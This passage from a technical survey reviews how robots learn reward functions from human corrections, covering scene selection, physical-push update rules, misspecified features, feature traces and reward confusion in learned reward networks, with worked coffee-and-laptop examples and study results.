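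He and Dragan tested this method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones, with a reward made up of six features. They compared the scenes it proposed with random scenes and with the most difficult ones, in which cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, whose true weights the researchers knew, the proposed scenes led to significantly lower regret in new traffic than either alternative. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing scenes. Nobody knew the experts' true weights, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The proposed scenes again did best, with the fewest violations.

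Difficult scenes did poorly because they resembled one another, and earlier revisions had probably already dealt with what made them hard. One of the proposed scenes was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the learned reward caused a crash. The experts also rated some scenes highly as edge cases because the car narrowly missed another vehicle, though it broke none of the seven rules. A search for rule violations would not have found those scenes. The system's proposals tend to produce failures, even though it doesn't search for them directly, because when plausible objectives call for different behavior in a scene, the robot's current choice is wrong under at least some of them.

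Disagreement can also be trivial, since two objectives may call for different paths whose rewards are almost equal. A correction there would be informative but hardly worth the person's time. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose scenes by regret. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest average regret over all objectives that are still plausible, and they show the environment where this lowest average is highest. In the coffee example, it is 0 in scene A, 0.10 units of path length in scene B and 0.38 in the shifted scene, so this rule also selects the shifted scene. If the lowest average regret reaches zero in every available environment, optimizing the average of the plausible rewards leads to optimal behavior in all of them.

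Kleine Buening and colleagues show the benefit in a maze with three goals and strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. After three rounds of chosen mazes, the learner has found all three goals and the lava. With random mazes, it misses some of the goals, and it learns nothing from the mazes that have no route to any goal.

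The results were mixed on harder control tasks, in which the learner could choose from 20 environments and the researchers tested its learned reward in ten others. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
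| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Choosing the environments clearly helped in the continuous maze and probably in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did at least as well, though the differences were within the margin of error. On those two tasks, both chosen and random environments did much better than a single environment. Every method observed 50 expert trajectories, so using more environments did not mean using more data. A team without the computing power to search for the best scene could therefore get much of the benefit by moving the objects around.

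### Choosing scenes for a human viewer

The calculations so far find scenes that are informative for a learning program, but a person who wants to spot an error needs scenes that show what the robot has learned. Huang and colleagues model a viewer who starts out unsure about the robot's objective and updates their beliefs about it after every trajectory. The robot picks the environments that most increase the probability the viewer gives to the robot's actual objective.

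In the driving simulator that Huang and colleagues used, which had 21,216 possible traffic situations, a viewer who reasoned perfectly could identify the car's objective from a single example, because every other candidate objective would have produced at least a slightly different path. People cannot see such small differences, so the researchers tried other models of the viewer. They tested these on 161 people, who watched a car's behavior and then had to pick out its trajectory in new situations. The best model assumed that viewers reject an objective only if its ideal path is visibly far from the path they saw. Examples chosen with this model taught people significantly more than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner.

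The more important comparison is with a random sequence of eight situations, over which the best model's advantage was not significant (p = 0.23). The researchers found one reason in the pattern of mistakes. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to expect it always to merge ahead. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen neither. When the robot also showed an example of every strategy, the model's advantage over random examples became barely significant (p = 0.049, without a correction for the number of comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy did not significantly outperform ordinary random ones.

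This suggests that repeated viewings of scene A could do harm, because a person who has seen only the detour may expect the arm to always go around the laptop. To correct that impression, the robot has to show a scene in which its objective leads to the other path. Across conditions in the study, the number of examples had almost no correlation with how well people did (r = 0.03). However, the method assumes that viewers already know which features the robot takes into account.

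### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot can also tell the person which part of the objective it is unsure about, instead of selecting a scene. Merker and colleagues look for features that the person neglected in earlier demonstrations. A feature's value should stay about the same from one demonstration to the next unless the person ignores it. How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, such as the tilt of a cup or the distance to a laptop. The researchers therefore first simulate many demonstrators, some of whom care about a given feature and some of whom don't, to see how much it varies in each case.

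The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features) with the variation it has observed, and picks the most probable set. High variation in a feature may mean that the person neglected it or that they don't care about it, and the demonstrations alone can't show which. The robot therefore says that it is uncertain about the feature and asks for a demonstration that focuses on it. When learning about that feature, it gives the new demonstrations extra weight and the old ones little. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. There was less to gain when the neglected feature was height above the table, because the initial demonstrations happened to do well on it.

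In the study with 12 people and a Franka arm, such a request raised the score by 0.021, while showing a rollout helped no more than giving no guidance. Much of the gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, those that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The special weighting is justified only if there is good reason to think the person attended to the feature, and naming the feature provides that reason. People who had watched a rollout often misidentified the feature that needed work.

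People could misunderstand even a correct explanation. After hearing that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the arm as far away as possible, while others brought it closer to show a safe working distance. The explanations did not reduce the effort people reported. Only five of the 12 people preferred them, and five preferred the rollout.

The study had few participants and only four features. The explanation always named the right feature, so the experiment did not test what happens when the robot detects the wrong one. If the robot asked about the height of the cup when the problem was the laptop, it would draw people's attention away from the error and then give their answers extra weight on the wrong feature.

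Asking for another demonstration also puts the work back on someone who has already had trouble conveying the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot choose pairs of trajectories for the person to compare, based on its estimate of what the person neglected. In simulation, with only a few questions answered, this did up to 30.8 percent better than standard methods of choosing comparisons. In a study with people, the better starting estimate and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

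### Errors that no choice of scene will reveal

These methods all rank scenes or questions using objectives or features the robot already has, so they can distinguish only between objectives the robot already considers possible. Suppose the person also minds coffee passing over a phone, but the robot has no feature for phones. Whatever the values of a and b, the robot predicts the same path with or without a phone on the table. It therefore gives the phone scene no extra priority, even though the person would object to the path there. More computing power would not change the ranking, because the missing feature is not in the calculation. He and Dragan's method lets the designer add a feature and then recalculate from all the earlier evidence, but the designer must first notice that something is missing.

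He and Dragan's system also needs a simulator and a realistic collection of scenes to choose from, and it isn't guaranteed to find the edge cases. If the laptop is never at the edge of the table in the simulator, the system will never propose scene B.

Random scenes from the robot's workplace are less efficient than scenes the robot chooses, but they do not depend on what the robot considers possible. If a phone lies under the arm's path in one scene out of a hundred, a person who watches 100 random scenes has a 63 percent chance of seeing the error. It therefore makes sense for the person to spend part of their time on random scenes.

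## Using a correction to update the reward function

The robot senses a push on its arm as a brief force at its joints. To learn from the push, it has to work out which path the person wanted and which reward weights would have led to that path, fast enough to change the rest of the motion. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) derived an update rule that runs while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues later added simulations and a second study with people.

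### From a push to new weights

The person touches the arm for a moment, but the reward function scores whole trajectories. The robot therefore spreads the push along its planned path:

τₕ = τᵣ + μ A⁻¹ u

Here τᵣ is the planned path and τₕ is the robot's guess at the path the person wants. The list u holds the force at each time step, which is zero except at the moment of the push, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbors, so a push bends the path smoothly between its two fixed ends instead of moving only one point. If there are three points between the ends and A ties each point only to the next one, a push that moves the middle point by 4 centimeters moves the other two by 2 centimeters each.

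The robot then adds up the features along both paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

new w = w + α · (φ(τₕ) − φ(τᵣ))

The number α is the step size. If the bent path stays closer to the table than the planned one, the weight on closeness to the table rises. A feature with the same total on both paths keeps its weight. The robot plans a new best path with the new weights and repeats the cycle at every time step while the person pushes.

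Throughout, the arm pulls toward its planned path like a spring. Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from start to goal each time, although only the part still ahead affects the motion. If the plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist a push, and the person could not feel whether the planned path still led somewhere else.

### Deriving the rule

The rule starts from the usual model of people as good but imperfect at getting what they want, called *noisily rational*, and adds the effort of pushing:

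P(τₕ | τᵣ, w) ∝ exp(w · φ(τₕ) − λ‖τₕ − τᵣ‖²)

The second term is the squared distance between the two paths, multiplied by a constant λ, and represents the effort. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by a sum over every path the person could have wanted, which takes too long during a push. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate this sum around the planned path, which is the best one under the current weights. This leaves

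P(τₕ | τᵣ, w) ≈ exp(w · (φ(τₕ) − φ(τᵣ)) − λ‖τₕ − τᵣ‖²)

They also assume a prior in which the true weights are probably close to the starting weights w₀, with a bell curve whose variance is α. If each correction is independent of the others once the weights are fixed, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add up. The most probable weights are then those that maximize

w · Σ(φ(τₕ) − φ(τᵣ)) − ‖w − w₀‖² / (2α)

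where the sum runs over all corrections so far. The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on w. The first part keeps growing as w moves in the direction of the feature differences, and the second part pulls w back toward w₀. They balance at

w = w₀ + α · Σ(φ(τₕ) − φ(τᵣ))

which is what the robot gets by adding α times the difference after each correction.

The derivation also shows that, for speed, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights and discards the others that fit. It therefore has no record of the scenes in which those other weights would lead to different behavior.

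Losey and colleagues measured part of this loss in simulation. A robot in a flat world carried coffee too high above a table, and a simulated person, following the model above, corrected it. On a normalized scale, the fast rule had a regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a fuller method that tracked the probabilities of two candidate objectives. The difference was small, but choosing between two candidates is much easier than learning several weights on a real arm.

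### Why learn weights instead of storing the new path

A simpler robot could keep the bent path without changing its weights, like the stored detour in the coffee example. Losey and colleagues simulated both kinds of robot on a task where the person did not want coffee carried over a laptop. The robot that learned weights followed the person's preferred path by itself after four corrections, while the one that only bent its path needed more because each push fixed only part of the motion.

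The main argument for learning weights is that they carry over to situations the person has not corrected, as with the second table. Losey and colleagues also describe a robot with two obstacles ahead of it. When the person pushes it away from the first, the robot increases the weight on distance from obstacles, and its new plan passes farther from both.

### A robot that yields and a robot that learns

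Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. Each person worked with a seven-jointed Kinova arm under two conditions. In one, the arm gave way to pushes and then returned to its old plan, while in the other it updated its weights and replanned. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or took it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice in each condition.

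The researchers could not observe what each person wanted, so they chose the true objective themselves. Before each task, they showed people the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to get the desired behavior while pushing the robot as little as possible.

People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated the two robots on seven-point scales, where higher is better.

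| Survey scale or question | Robot that yields | Robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correcting | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences were significant, but the last was not. People thought the learning robot understood them far better, yet they did not find its responses to their pushes easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot sometimes seemed to switch into another mode and then do things correctly.

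The experiment showed that people can fix a task with a few pushes, but it made the learning problem easy. The robot's objective had only two features, speed and the one that was wrong, and only the second feature's weight was unknown, so the robot could not attribute a push to the wrong cause. The researchers also scored only the feature that needed correcting, in the same task where people had corrected it. They did not test whether the arm still avoided the laptop after it was moved. Bajcsy and colleagues write that how and when to generalize a learned objective to new instances of a task remains an open question. Robohub's plain-language account of their work, *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), lists the same question.

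### Updating one feature at a time

With more features, the unintended side effects of a push also change the weights. Someone who presses the arm down toward the table may tilt the cup, and the rule changes the weights for both height and tilt. The same group addressed this problem in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). In the abstract, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), they note that real users' corrections do not isolate exactly what was wrong.

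Losey and colleagues assume that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path would change if it adjusted each weight in turn, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. This is too slow to compute during a push, so they also assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then finds the feature whose total changed most, updates that feature's weight as before, and leaves the other weights alone. The features need a common scale, since otherwise the choice would depend on whether the robot measures height in meters or centimeters.

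In simulation, the two rules gave the same results when the person pushed perfectly. The researchers then simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the original rule, partly to undo what they had taught it by accident, and 3.56 with the one-feature rule.

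The results were less clear with real people. Twelve participants corrected a Kinova arm whose objective had three features: path length, distance from the table, and the angle of the cup. Only the table weight was wrong in one task, while both the table and cup weights were wrong in the other. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using but not how to teach the robot.

When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule produced final weights that agreed more closely with the true ones, and the path planned from them had less regret. When only the table weight was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the cup weight better, but the robot's final path was farther from the desired height than with the original rule (p < 0.001). The path may have been farther off because the one-feature rule did not update the table weight at all when a push changed the cup's angle more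 than its height.

In both tasks, the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported having to undo fewer mistakes. It did not significantly change how hard or how long people pushed, or the overall regret of the arm's actual motion. This study came closer than the first to evaluating the objective itself, because the researchers compared the learned weights with the true ones. But they computed regret only for the task people had just corrected, not for a new arrangement of the table.

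### Both rules in the coffee example

The two rules can go wrong in different ways in the coffee example. The robot starts with penalties a = 0 and b = 0, and the person moves it from the straight path to the detour in scene A. The original rule raises each penalty by the step size times the number of crossings the correction removed, which is one for both. With a step size of 3 and a fixed weight on path length, this gives a = 3 and b = 3.

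The two changes are equal, so in practice a little noise or a small difference in scaling would determine which one the one-feature rule selects. The result is either a = 3 and b = 0 or a = 0 and b = 3. The table compares the resulting paths with those the person wants in scene A, in scene B (where the laptop is under the detour), in the shifted scene (where the straight path crosses the laptop but not the center), and in a scene with no laptop.

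| Weights | Scene A | Scene B | Shifted scene | No laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's: a = 4, b = 0 | Detour | Straight | Detour | Straight |
| All features: a = 3, b = 3 | Detour | Straight | Detour | Detour (wrong) |
| One feature, laptop: a = 3, b = 0 | Detour | Straight | Detour | Straight |
| One feature, center: a = 0, b = 3 | Detour | Detour (wrong) | Straight (wrong) | Detour (wrong) |

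The original rule keeps the coffee away from the laptop in every scene. Its mistake is to avoid the center of an empty table, which adds 2 units of length for no benefit, because the straight path has a penalty of 10 + 3 = 13 and the detour has a penalty of 12. The one-feature rule makes no mistakes if it uses the laptop as its feature. If it uses the center, the robot carries coffee over the laptop in two scenes, with a regret of 6 in scene B and 2 in the shifted scene.

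A different step size would not fix the original rule. The rule always raises a and b equally in scene A, so both equal some value c. On the empty table, the robot takes the straight path only if c is below 2. In the shifted scene, it avoids the laptop only if c is above 2. No value of c gives the right path in both, and more corrections in scene A would only raise c.

A correction in another scene can help. If the person sees the needless detour on the empty table and pushes the arm back onto the straight path, the corrected path crosses the center once more than the planned one. The rule lowers b from 3 to 0 and leaves a at 3, which gives the right path in all four scenes. The weight a is still 1 too low, so the arm would not take a detour 3.5 units longer than the straight path, though the person would accept it. However, the person has to watch the arm cross an empty table and care enough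 about a slightly long path to correct it.

The one-feature rule can also undo an earlier success. Suppose it updated the center's weight, b, and the person then corrects the arm in scene B by moving it from the detour to the straight path. This removes one crossing of the laptop and adds one crossing of the center, so the two features tie again. If the rule updates b here too, b falls from 3 to 0, which returns both weights to zero. The arm then behaves correctly in scene B but will carry coffee over the laptop the next time it is in scene A. The original rule would have changed both weights, giving a = 3 and b = 0.

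The one-feature rule assumes that the feature the person cares about changes more than the others. This often holds when the other changes come from an unsteady hand, as with the simulated person who pulled the cup toward their body. In scene A, the two features change together because the laptop is at the center, so even a perfectly steady hand would produce the same tie. Both rules also assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Treating the push as a prohibition on the straight path wouldn't help either, because the push still wouldn't show whether the prohibition applies on an empty table.

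### Reading several pushes together

Both rules treat each correction as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this leads to the wrong conclusion. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries toward the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push toward the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the bag's shape does not matter.

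Their method instead scores the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate set of weights:

D(w) = Σᵢ δᴷ⁻ⁱ · R(τᵢ) − κ · Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²

Here τᵢ is the path after push i, R(τᵢ) is its reward under the weights w, and uᵢ is the force of the push. The number δ reduces the influence of earlier pushes, and κ sets the penalty for effort. The robot then compares this score with the highest score that any K pushes could have achieved under the same weights. An objective becomes more probable if the person's pushes were close to the best way of pursuing it. The robot calculates the highest scores in advance, so it can update its estimate during the task.

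Nine people tested the method on two real Franka arms with a bag of groceries, for five rounds each. The robot had to identify the correct reward function out of three. It was right 82 percent of the time when it interpreted the pushes as a sequence, 53 percent when it used only the final path, and 31 percent when it treated each push separately. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Another 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct it almost completely. With two robots, the sequence was clearly more informative.

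The grocery study tested whether the robot could recognize an objective from a short list the researchers had written, in the same scene where people gave the corrections. A sequence of pushes helps when they are steps in one plan. In scene A, the robot would not be able to tell from a sequence whether the pushes were about the laptop or the center of the table.

Mehta and Losey also get more comparisons from a single correction, by generating many small variations of the path the person chose and training a neural network to score that path above all of them. The person could have chosen any of these variations but did not, so each one adds a little evidence about what the person prefers.

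### Learning from when people step in

People also convey something by letting the robot continue until they decide to intervene. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict this moment from features of the motion, such as how directly the arm heads for its goal and how easily an onlooker could tell where it is going. Bayes' rule then turns the prediction around. If a person steps in at time t, a goal becomes more probable the more strongly the model would have expected an intervention at that time, given that goal:

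P(goal | t, planned path) ∝ P(t | goal, planned path)

The timing of a correction helped the robot guess the person's goal early, from the start of the correction and its initial direction. It added little when the robot tried to learn the task's precise constraints. Timing can also reflect what people think of the robot. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent.

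Wang and Fitzgerald use the same kind of evidence to learn a value function, which scores the state of the motion at each moment. They build two sets of comparisons from the 876 corrections by 120 people. For the first, they assume that the person sees the motion as getting steadily worse until they intervene, so they rank each moment above the next. For the second, they compare the corrected path with the rest of the planned path at 30 matching points and rank the corrected path higher at each.

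The set of comparisons from after the intervention was best for finding the goal of the task, while the set from before it best predicted how soon a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 seconds for the other set. A method that kept a separate value function for each set did well on both tests, though not significantly better than the best single set on either. Simple weighted sums of features were much worse than neural networks at finding the goal, which suggests that the linear reward in the original update rule may be too simple to capture some of what people respond to.

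The combined method worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data. This result shows generalization to new people in the same pick-and-place setting, but not to new kinds of scenes. The researchers had also trained the value functions with the true goals, so the functions' success at finding goals is weaker evidence that they captured other preferences. No robot acted on the learned values, so the study could not show whether they would lead to better behavior or fewer corrections.

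### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

The tie in scene A disappears if the person can correct the scene. Ngui and colleagues have the robot replay the same motion while the person moves objects around in extended reality until the motion becomes acceptable. In scene A, the person would leave the arm on the straight path and slide the laptop out from under it. The path crosses the center before and after the edit, but it crosses the laptop only before. If the robot applied the original rule to this difference with a step of 3, it would get a = 3 and b = 0 from one correction.

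Ngui and colleagues train neural networks to learn a feature from a series of such edits instead of using this rule. In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. The researchers then moved the laptop and checked where the learned feature was high. After ordinary corrections to the arm, none of the models had linked the feature to the laptop, and all of them still marked the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. After edits to the scene, a model that described each object by its position relative to the gripper came close to the true feature. Two models that had to learn these relations marked too wide an area.

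Moving the laptop before the test exposed an error that a test in the original scene could have missed. But the researchers produced all the corrections and edits themselves, so it is not yet clear whether ordinary users' edits would be as informative. The method also learns what to avoid, but not how much avoiding it matters compared with, for example, keeping the path short. Ngui and colleagues suggest that edits that stop just where the motion becomes acceptable could provide this information.

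## Corrections about things the robot does not represent

Suppose the laptop is gone and a phone lies at the center of the table. The person would accept up to four extra units of path length to keep coffee away from the phone. The robot still has only two weights, a for the laptop and b for the center, both at zero. It takes the straight path, and the person pushes it onto the detour. The ordinary update rule shifts the weights of the features that changed. Since the laptop is gone and the robot has no feature for phones, the whole correction goes to b, which rises to 3 with a step size of 3.

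| Scene | Path the person wants | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at the center | Detour | Straight (wrong) | Detour |
| Phone at the edge, under the detour | Straight | Straight | Detour (wrong) |
| Empty table | Straight | Straight | Detour (wrong) |

Someone who checks the corrected scene sees a success, but the robot now does worse than before in the other two scenes. With the phone at the edge, it carries coffee over the phone, at a regret of 6. Further corrections cannot fix this, because a robot without a phone feature cannot distinguish the first scene from the last. In the earlier coffee scenes, the right weights were always among those that fit the corrections, whereas here the robot cannot represent the right weights at all.

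### Learning less from a push the robot cannot explain

A robot might at least detect that no objective it can represent explains a person's push well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) measures this with β, a constant in the usual model of people as noisily rational. β sets how closely people's choices follow their objective. Most methods fix it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's features do not cover what the person cares about.

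They assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then tries to get that change with little effort. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty weight on effort. The difference in the denominator is the effort that the known features cannot account for. Suppose the robot represents only height above the table, k is 2 and λ is 1. A push of 3 units down and 4 units sideways has a squared size of 25. A push of 3 units straight down would have changed the height by the same amount, with a squared size of 9. This gives β̂ = 2/32, or about 0.06. If the sideways part is only half a unit, β̂ is 4.

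The size of β̂ means little by itself, so the researchers calibrated it. Twelve people each made single corrections to a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of its cup. The researchers then computed β̂ with different features on the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a feature missing from the list still noticeably changed the features on it, and the ordinary rule would have learned from those changes.

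The new rule multiplies the ordinary update by p, the probability that the known features explain the push:

new w = w + α · p · (φ(τₕ) − φ(τᵣ))

When p is 1 this is the ordinary rule, and when p is 0 the robot keeps its old weights.

In a second study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature, and in those the new rule led to lower regret, the difference in feature totals between the desired path and the actual one (p = 0.001). The weights also moved around less. When the robot had the relevant feature, the two rules did not differ significantly. People noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since a robot that discounts a push about the cup's angle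 avoids learning something false about the table but still does not learn to hold the cup upright.

The estimate fails when a feature the robot represents happens to vary with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate a path that kept the cup away from their own body. The robot represented efficiency, the table and a laptop. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence from a single such path that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people cut straight past the laptop, and their paths produced low confidence in every objective. The phone at the center resembles the case where the paths stayed clear of the laptop. A push straight off the center is also the weakest push that leaves the center, so u equals u*, β̂ has no upper limit, and the robot makes a full update toward the wrong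 objective.

The opposite error also occurs, because the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's feature favored lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature, and it took all 12 demonstrations to identify the objective clearly.

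### Teaching the missing feature

Low confidence can also prompt the robot to ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests *feature traces* when β̂ falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the gripper above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. The feature should fall steadily along each trace.

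A neural network φ learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. For two states s and s′ on a trace, it models the probability that s has more of the feature as

exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

and training makes the earlier state come out higher. Every pair of states on a trace is a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, supplies 741 of them, and ten such traces supply 7,410. The training data also mark the starting points of all traces as equal to one another, and likewise the end points, so that the traces share one scale. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the push it could not explain, and updates the new weight.

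Traces include states that good demonstrations avoid. When the task is carrying coffee, a trace starts with the cup above the laptop. Nobody showing how to carry coffee properly holds it there, so demonstrations give the robot little information about how bad that would be.

The researchers compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. On a real arm, in three tasks with one missing feature each, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true one for every amount of data up to ten traces or demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states. The comparison used 10,000 states from the arm's whole reachable space, many of them far from any trace, so it was a stronger test than repeating the corrected task. The paths planned for 100 random pairs of start and goal also scored better.

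Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to untrained networks. But the researchers had told them which feature to teach, whereas a person who has just pushed a robot arm away from something may not be able to say what bothered them. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people could trace something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches the features one at a time and then demonstrates how to combine them.

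Traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes. The experts had to give traces with the laptop in several places for the feature to work with the laptop in a new place. If a cup always stands beside the laptop, every movement of the arm changes the arm's distance from both, so in the laptop-and-cup test by Ngui and colleagues, only edits to the scene could separate the two. The model that succeeded can learn from traces made by moving the arm or by editing the scene, because sliding the laptop to the left changes its input in the same way as moving the gripper to the right. The original feature-trace network could not link the feature to the laptop even after scene edits.

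Ngui and colleagues also taught a preference that depends on an object's property: avoid the laptop when the cup is open, but not when it is closed. They gave equal numbers of traces with an open cup and with a closed cup, and marked the closed-cup traces as showing no preference. The original network had no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. Two models that represent the scene as a graph of objects came close to zero error for the closed cup. The researchers entered properties such as "open" by hand. They have not yet studied whether ordinary users would choose to move the laptop or the arm.

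### Reward functions with no list of features

If the reward function is a neural network that takes in the raw state, designers do not have to list features. The network can represent a phone if its inputs include one, but it can also represent many things that merely appeared alongside the phone in the training data.

Much of the later work on this problem starts from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), in which Tien, He and colleagues trained small networks on 52,326 comparisons between simulated trajectories. A known true reward decided each comparison. They tested the networks on comparisons between new trajectories of the same kind, then trained a policy to maximize the learned reward.

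| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so poor policy training does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the distance between spoon and mouth rises and falls with the signed difference between their positions. The network used the signed difference, which keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, high rewards had coincided with slightly faster joint movement, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

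Tien and colleagues then varied the network's inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds improved the reaching policy almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, where the network misused a relevant input. Removing a relevant input reduced performance the most. When the feeding network could not observe the food, success fell from 97 to 4 percent. The spoon reached the mouth, but the food had fallen off. This is the same problem as in the phone example, but in a network. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

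*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem *reward confusion* and compares it to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so that "run right" and "get the coin" fit the training equally well. The same thing happens in reward models for chatbots. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), factors such as an answer's length and style can raise its score without making it better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reviews evidence that combining several reward models makes such errors less harmful but does not remove them.

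One remedy is to ask people why they prefer one trajectory to another. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had simulated robot arms handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same color within each training task, and the researchers swapped the colors at test time. Their method divides the network's internal description of a trajectory into a part that aligns with the text of the stated reason ("the cube is larger") and a remainder. The first part is trained to account for the preference, and the remainder is trained to score both trajectories equally.

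A network trained only on preferences for picking up the cube chose correctly 54 percent of the time when the colors were swapped. Training on a second task, with the opposite color pairing, raised this to 60 percent, and adding reasons raised it to 82 percent. Doubling the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task brought the method with reasons to 91 percent but barely helped the competing methods. Providing reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still gave 78 percent accuracy. All of this was in simulation. A program wrote the reasons, which in the cube tasks always named the true cause, and a person who has to explain a shove afterward may be less reliable.

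### Whether richer features help

Richer features have helped in some of these experiments and hurt in others. Tien and colleagues could not get a network to learn the scratching motion from detailed measurements, even with more data and a larger network, but performance rose sharply once they supplied a ready-made input for "has scratched". Larger networks did not reliably help. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training states (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23), but farther from it on the states that the policy reached while maximizing the learned reward (0.71 against 0.60). With feature traces, Bobu and colleagues had trouble when they gave the network all 97 available numbers about the arm and the objects, because many of these duplicated one another, so they cut the inputs to 36 and then trained on positions or orientation alone. For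 the hardest feature, which involved two objects, the network captured the fine detail only when its inputs were just the nine relevant numbers.

The phone example shows both effects. If the robot has a phone feature, the phone takes the laptop's place in scenes A and B. With the same range of weights, 14.3 percent of the objectives that fit the correction make the robot carry coffee over the phone once it moves to the edge. Without the phone feature, every remaining value of b made the robot do this. Now suppose the robot also has a feature for a place mat, which the person does not care about and which stays at the center when the phone moves. If the mat's weight can also be anything from 0 to 4, the share of remaining objectives that fail at the edge rises to 51 percent. A prior that puts high probability on most weights being zero would lower this figure.

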